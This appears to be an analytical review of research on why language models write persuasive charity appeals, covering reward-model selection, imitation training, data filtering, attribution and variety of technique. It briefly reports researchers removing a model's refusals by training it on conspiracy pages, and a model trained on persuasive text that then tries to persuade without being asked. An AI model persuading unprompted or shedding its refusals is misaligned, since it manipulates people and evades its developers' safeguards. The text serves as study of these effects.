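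A reward model is trained on both successful and unsuccessful conversations, so it can learn what distinguishes a good reply from a bad one. With thousands of examples, the effects of unusually stubborn or agreeable listeners partly cancel out. Most fundraising letters in a training corpus come with no record of whether they worked.

The reward model only chose among Llama's own replies, so Llama must have been able to write the more persuasive ones before the persuasion training. Its difficulty was in choosing which to use. This fits the earlier finding that models often write good messages but are poor at predicting which of two similar messages will work better.

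The benefit of choosing also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one of 12 is

1.63 × r × s,

where s is the standard deviation of their effects and r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects. A model that writes 12 nearly identical replies leaves little to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the reward model added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

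More facts probably explain only part of the reward model's success. It increased the number of fact-checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. The researchers estimated 0.30 points per claim from their prompts, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from rhetorical skill, such as better-chosen arguments, better timing or a more suitable tone.

The failure of imitation doesn't rule out that models learn from human appeals, because models wrote the persuasive side of every conversation Llama copied. Llama had already learned from sample dialogues how to hold a conversation, so more examples of other models' arguments may have been too similar to what it already did. A closer test of the training-text explanation would use appeals written by successful human fundraisers.

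### When copying did help

Dalmiere and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy web pages until it complied. They then trained one copy on claims paired with persuasive arguments. They gave another copy the same training, followed by preference training that taught it to favour arguments that had changed people's minds over less effective arguments for the same claim.

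The 835 participants read texts on ten political issues. Training on arguments increased the average attitude change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale (*d* = 0.30). The preference training added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03).

This shows that imitation can make a model more persuasive, but this model had already been trained on conspiracy pages, which may have made it worse at arguing about ordinary politics. The persuasive arguments may mainly have taught it to write a clear case again. The preference training reused the same arguments, so it provided little new information. With about 175 people in each of these groups, the study could have missed a benefit of around *d* = 0.2.

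Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their experiment, and their finding that GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text conflicts with many other studies. The much larger conversation experiments are therefore better evidence about the value of feedback, though they don't prove that feedback always beats imitation.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on tweets and their likes, and also tested how well it wrote. One copy learned to write a tweet that would get a given number of likes. A second copy had the same training but also learned from pairs of similar tweets to turn the less popular one into the more popular one. Based on its ratings, their judge, a model trained on likes, would prefer the second copy's tweets about 64% of the time.

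One would expect this if comparisons teach a model more about what works than isolated successes do. But no audience saw these tweets. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also improved small models by rewarding successful persuasion, but in simulated settings. Neither result shows how much such training would increase donations.

### Does post-training hold back pressure?

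Post-training can also make models less likely to use certain techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues found that chatbots rarely used time pressure, but they tested only post-trained assistants. The underlying base models may use it much more often.

Developers have a reason to discourage false urgency, since it was one of the manipulative cues Akbulut and colleagues looked for. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude with a written "constitution", a set of principles the model uses to critique and revise its own answers. If such principles include discouraging manipulation, a model could learn to delete an invented deadline from its draft. It might also learn to avoid true deadlines, because they are often worded the same way as invented ones.

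The refusals that Dalmiere and colleagues ran into show that post-training can suppress persuasion altogether. Later training can also make a model try to persuade more often. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on harmless persuasive text. The model then tried to persuade without being asked in 59% of tests about conspiracy theories, up from 23%. The tests did not measure whether these attempts would have changed anyone's mind.

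There is little sign that developers had made the commercial models in the 24-model experiment less persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote every political message the researchers requested. The researchers also argue that training a model to be generally less persuasive could damage related skills, such as creative writing.

If a base model used far more deadlines in its appeals than its post-trained version did, the counts from assistants would underestimate how much models learn to use deadlines in pretraining. But urgency still wouldn't explain why assistants raise more money than people do, since they would be doing so after post-training had removed most of the deadlines.

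### Removing persuasive text before pretraining

The most direct test would be to pretrain two models on nearly identical text, one with fundraising appeals and one without, and compare how much money the appeals each model writes raise. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this kind of experiment for dangerous knowledge, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked much of that knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

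Filtering persuasive text out of the data before pretraining is a cleaner test than trying to remove the skill from a trained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a base model has it. If a model still wrote good appeals after an attempted removal, researchers couldn't tell whether the skill came from other text or the removal had failed.

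Persuasion may be harder to filter out of training data than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering might therefore remove the text of a famous fundraising letter but not the habit of telling a story about one person, which a model could also learn from novels, news reports or gossip. If a model trained without fundraising appeals still told moving stories, that would be evidence only against the claim that it learned storytelling from appeals, because it might have picked up the habit from other training text.

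Researchers would also have to replace the text they removed. Deleting charity appeals removes facts about wells, diseases and refugees, and a model that knew less about these subjects might write worse appeals for that reason alone. The replacement text should cover the same causes in a neutral style and contain the same number of tokens. Filtering single sentences or words instead of whole documents would preserve more of these facts, because a page about water supplies may contain only one plea for money.

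The models would not have to be very large. In the 24-model experiment, Qwen1.5 7B was about as persuasive in a single message as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. But it was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A cheap version of the test might therefore produce models that write too poorly to persuade anyone.

Another test would be to add persuasive text to the training data, but this also requires human readers to judge whether the model's writing persuades them. Myntti and colleagues, for example, trained models on single registers but tested them only on benchmark questions.

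### Tracing an appeal to its sources

Training data attribution estimates how much each training document affected a model's predictions, without requiring researchers to pretrain several models. One common approach compares gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would change each of the model's parameters. If a document and a persuasive appeal would change the parameters in similar ways, learning from the document probably made the model more likely to produce the appeal.

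The closest example to persuasion concerns advocacy on Wikipedia. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studies 125 edits about animal welfare made by a group of volunteers. For each question put to Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers ranked 72 Wikipedia sections by estimated influence, half of which contained the volunteers' edits. Sections with those edits made up 68% of the top five for questions about animal welfare, but only 52% for other questions about the same companies and organizations.

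The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model on the volunteers' text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Its perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4. This confirms that the text affected the model, but training on animal welfare text would be expected to help a model predict more of it. The researchers measured what the model had learned about the topic, not whether it had become more persuasive.

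Tracing persuasive skill would require a way to separate technique from topic. Researchers could take two versions of a sentence in a Clearwell appeal, one with a deadline and one without, and trace the difference

log p(version with deadline) − log p(version without deadline).

Because documents about wells should make both versions more likely, much of their influence would cancel out. If the documents that most increased the difference were fundraising letters, the model probably learned from them when to use a deadline. If they were marketing manuals, it probably learned this from advice, and if they were post-training examples, it probably learned it from its training as an assistant. Tracing could explain only why the model wrote the deadline, and researchers would still need to test it on donors to find out whether it worked.

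The estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the documents or changed their weight in training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. So even a clear link to fundraising letters would not show that training on more of them would make the model a better fundraiser. To show that the letters mattered, researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether its appeals raised less money.

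## Is a model's repertoire wider than one human writer's?

A language model can probably produce more persuasion techniques than any one fundraiser, but no study seems to have compared a model fairly with an individual writer. The closest comparison counted 35 techniques for five models and 27 for a crowd of people, using samples of very different sizes. There is better evidence that training on many people's work can remove mistakes that only a few of them make. But this training keeps the mistakes most of them share, and it can narrow the range of techniques a model uses.

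### One writer or all of them?

The training-text explanation compares a model with one human writer, not with all human writers together. Suppose ten fundraisers each rely on two techniques, and no two of them share a technique, so the group uses 20 in total. A model that uses six techniques has a wider repertoire than any one fundraiser but a narrower one than the group.

A model also doesn't normally use every technique it can. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, for example, Llama used scarcity well when told to but almost never used it otherwise. A charity that asks for an appeal without naming techniques gets the ones the model tends to use, even if the model can use many others.

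### What one person uses

The Persuasion for Good donation conversations come closest to recording individual repertoires. Petrova and colleagues found that persuaders used an average of 4.4 different strategies per conversation, from a list of 41. The standard deviation was 1.6, and nobody used more than ten.

The conversations were too short to show a person's full repertoire. Persuaders sent about ten messages each, and the labelling allowed only one strategy per message. Greetings, acknowledgements and the like made up 44% of messages, which left about 5.8 persuasive messages per persuader. Persuaders therefore used a new strategy in roughly three out of four persuasive messages, and many would probably have used more strategies in a longer conversation.

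The setting may also have made people's repertoires look wider than they are. When Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected the conversations for *Persuasion for Good*, they gave persuaders tips on different strategies, with example sentences. Some people may have used techniques they would not have thought of themselves.

The posts in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* could provide a better measure. The members of the public wrote only about two each, which is too few, but the 16 students wrote about 300, or roughly 19 each. Someone could label the techniques in each student's posts and compare them with the techniques in sets of 19 posts by GPT-4.5. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg did not do this, so their remark about narrow personal repertoires is a reasonable guess.

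Some evidence suggests that people fall back on one approach out of habit. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, asked 781 people to describe the last restaurant they had visited with three to five positive adjectives. Some of them also had to persuade, and would earn $1 each time a future participant chose their restaurant. The persuaders' words averaged 4.17 for emotion on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.97 for the people who only described.

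The researchers told another group of persuaders that their readers were scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts. In a separate survey, people had said that rational appeals would work better on such readers, but these persuaders used words that were just as emotional (4.18). In an earlier experiment, people still shifted towards emotional words while trying to remember an eight-digit number, which suggests that the habit takes little thought.

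These are small differences in short lists of adjectives, and the researchers didn't test whether emotional words put the scientists off. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, Rocklage wonders whether people would use less emotional language in a boardroom or a formal letter of recommendation. The study is therefore only weak evidence that fundraisers have narrow repertoires. Models also have habits, since being told to persuade mostly makes them use their most common techniques even more.

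### Thirty-five techniques against twenty-seven

Poungpeth and colleagues found 35 of the 40 techniques on their list in models' replies to everyday questions, and 27 in people's replies on Reddit. Twenty-six techniques appeared in both, and threats appeared only in people's replies.

The models' total came from 7,657 turns and the people's from 372 replies, so a rare technique had about 20 times as many chances to appear in the models' text. Suppose that models and people both use some technique in one reply out of 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is

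1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 31% for 372 replies and 99.95% for 7,657. The gap of eight techniques could easily come from this difference alone.

Labelling mistakes were common and probably widen the gap, because a technique seems to count once it receives a single label. The models' text could receive up to about 23,000 labels, compared with only about 700 for the people's text, excluding replies without any technique. There were therefore far more chances for a mistake to add a technique to the models' list.

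A fairer method would be to draw 372 model turns at random, count the techniques in them, and repeat this many times. This would still compare five models with many Reddit users. Someone who used one technique in a single comment may use a dozen others elsewhere, so we can't tell from these data how wide any individual's repertoire is.

### Counting how often each technique appears

A simple count treats a technique that appears once as equal to one that appears in every appeal. The effective number of techniques takes frequency into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each technique among all the techniques used, their entropy is

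H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

and the effective number is exp(H). It is the number of equally common techniques that would have the same entropy.

A writer who uses two techniques equally often has an entropy of ln 2 and an effective number of 2. A model that can use 20 techniques, but uses one 70% of the time and splits the other 30% evenly among the rest, has an entropy of about 1.49 and an effective number of about 4.5. The model can use ten times as many techniques as the writer, but its repertoire in practice is only a little over twice as wide. If it used its most common technique 90% of the time, its effective number would fall to about 1.9, below the writer's.

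Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of their conversations using a set of ten persuasion strategies. The effective number of strategies, calculated from the counts, is about 8. This figure pools all the persuaders, so it doesn't show how many strategies each one used. It could be the same whether each persuader used only one strategy or all ten.

The effective number can also mislead unless it is reported with the share of the most common item. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 750 replies to a request for a metaphor about time. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of the replies, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.2, because some models listed several metaphors, which added many rare ones. Among the 617 replies that used only one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. An appeal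 that combines a deadline, a story and a mention of other donors could inflate a model's effective number in the same way.

Variety within one message may help in texts longer than a social media post. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that replies combining logical, emotional and credibility appeals persuaded people 57% of the time, compared with 31% for replies that relied on credibility alone. The combination may not have caused the difference, because the writers chose their own appeals and a reply that contains all three is probably longer and more carefully written.

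### How a model can beat the people it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate people can sometimes do better than the best of them. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

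The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. If a model gives an option the probability p, then at temperature τ it chooses that option with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the players' mix of moves, including their blunders. At a temperature close to 0, it nearly always plays the players' most common move. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every source contributes equally to every situation, a model that reproduces the mix can't outperform its best source, because its expected score is the average of the sources' expected scores.

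Voting works when people make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% choose each of six worse moves. A model that copies this mix plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that picks the most common move always plays it. In the chess experiments, most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where low temperature avoided serious errors.

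Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated up to 1,500 were not varied enough for voting to help. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but they don't explain the gap between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The researchers claim only that voting removes errors, not that it lets a model find solutions beyond human experts.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts so that the researchers knew exactly what each source got wrong. They simulated 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, with random errors in the rest. A model trained on the simulated writers' text answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

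Many faults in charity appeals are like these random errors. One writer forgets to name the charity, another buries the request for money, and a third writes a clumsy sentence. Few people make the same mistake in the same place, so a model that writes what is most typical will usually avoid all three. That may be enough for it to write better appeals than amateurs do.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg did not deliberately use this mechanism in the donation experiments, because they left GPT-4.5's temperature at its default. Post-training may concentrate a model's output in a similar way, but Zhang and colleagues did not study that.

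### Mistakes that most fundraisers share

Voting can't remove a mistake that most writers make. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. In fundraising, for example, most writers might rely on one child's story because everyone believes it works, or use emotional language with readers who would prefer evidence. Practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade, which suggests that experience doesn't reliably correct such beliefs.

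When writers share a mistake, voting can make a model worse. In the invented corpus from earlier, urgency is the most common technique but persuades only 2% of readers, compared with 3% for stories and 4% for social proof. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature.

| Temperature | Urgency | Stories | Social proof | Readers persuaded | Effective number of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
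| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

The model becomes less persuasive because the most common technique is the weakest. It also uses a narrower range of techniques, because the process that removes individual writers' mistakes also removes their less common techniques. This is a problem for the training-text explanation, according to which models have a wide repertoire.

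Abreu and colleagues describe another way to beat every source, which could preserve variety. A model can learn each subject from the people who know it best, provided that they write more about it than others do. For two writers, a and b, the condition is that the average of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

over the model's tasks is positive. Here r is how well each writer does on a task, and g is each writer's share of the text about it. In their simulations, a model could reach high accuracy even when each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew.

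This supports the training-text explanation more than voting does. People who tell stories well probably tell more of them, and disaster charities write most of the appeals about floods. A model could therefore learn storytelling from good storytellers and emergency appeals from people with experience of emergencies, and be competent at both even if no single fundraiser had both skills.

However, the condition may fail for knowledge of which persuasion techniques work, because the people who know the most about this may write the smallest share of the text.

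A model might also combine knowledge that no single person had in full. Abreu and colleagues studied this with questions that required one fact from each of two simulated experts. A fundraising model could combine a hospital's way of telling a patient's story with a radio station's way of mentioning another donor's gift, even if nobody had combined them before. But the questions in these experiments had correct answers, whereas the best appeal depends on who reads it. Neither paper tested whether a model can learn to persuade people better than its sources do.

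### Do models all write alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. The researchers gave each model 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

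When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the clearest examples were in marketing copy. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe phone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

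These scores make the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with between 20% and 32% of pairs above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models probably do converge somewhat, but less than the headline figures suggest.

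The scores also don't show that models are more repetitive than people, because Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of them. People, like models, might compare time to a river more often than to anything else.

Similarity scores don't measure how many techniques a model uses either. Two appeals for Clearwell, the invented well charity, might be rated as similar because both are about clean water, even though one relies on a deadline and the other on Amina's walk. Models differ in how often they use each technique. Poungpeth and colleagues found that Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than the average for their five models, while GPT-5 used framing 8 points more often than average.

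The closest evidence about charity appeals covers only their length. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, the length of GPT-4.5's posts had a standard deviation of 2.7 words. The reported differences between the groups imply standard deviations of about 8 words for the students' posts and 12 for the public's, so the human posts varied in length three to four times as much under the same character limit. This compares one model with groups of people, and it doesn't show that the model's posts were equally uniform in technique.

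Changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. The prompts mostly made the most common idea less frequent, without clearly adding new ones.

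### What donors would see

A model can widen each charity's repertoire while narrowing the range of appeals that donors receive. If the ten fundraisers with two techniques each work for ten different charities, a donor on all ten mailing lists sees 20 equally common techniques. If every charity then switches to the model with an effective number of 4.5, each charity's range more than doubles, but the range the donor sees falls from 20 to 4.5.

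It is unclear whether this would reduce donations. A technique might become less persuasive when every letter uses it, and donors might start to recognise the style and distrust it. But most people don't read ten appeals side by side, and a donor who likes stories may be happy to read another.

The closest evidence comes from a quiz in which a persuader tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers on ten questions. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not.

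The researchers link this decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable, since it argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. The human persuaders had the same instructions, so dishonesty alone doesn't explain why the decline occurred only with Claude. Claude's style may have become familiar, or its confidence may have made its errors more damaging. Neither explanation would necessarily apply to honest appeals that arrive weeks apart.

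The cancer-charity experiments can't settle the question, because participants saw GPT-4.5's posts next to human ones. Part of the model's lead may have come from standing out against plainer posts, and that advantage would disappear if every charity used the same model. Researchers could send some donors a year of appeals from one model and other donors a year of appeals from many people, then compare each group's total donations.
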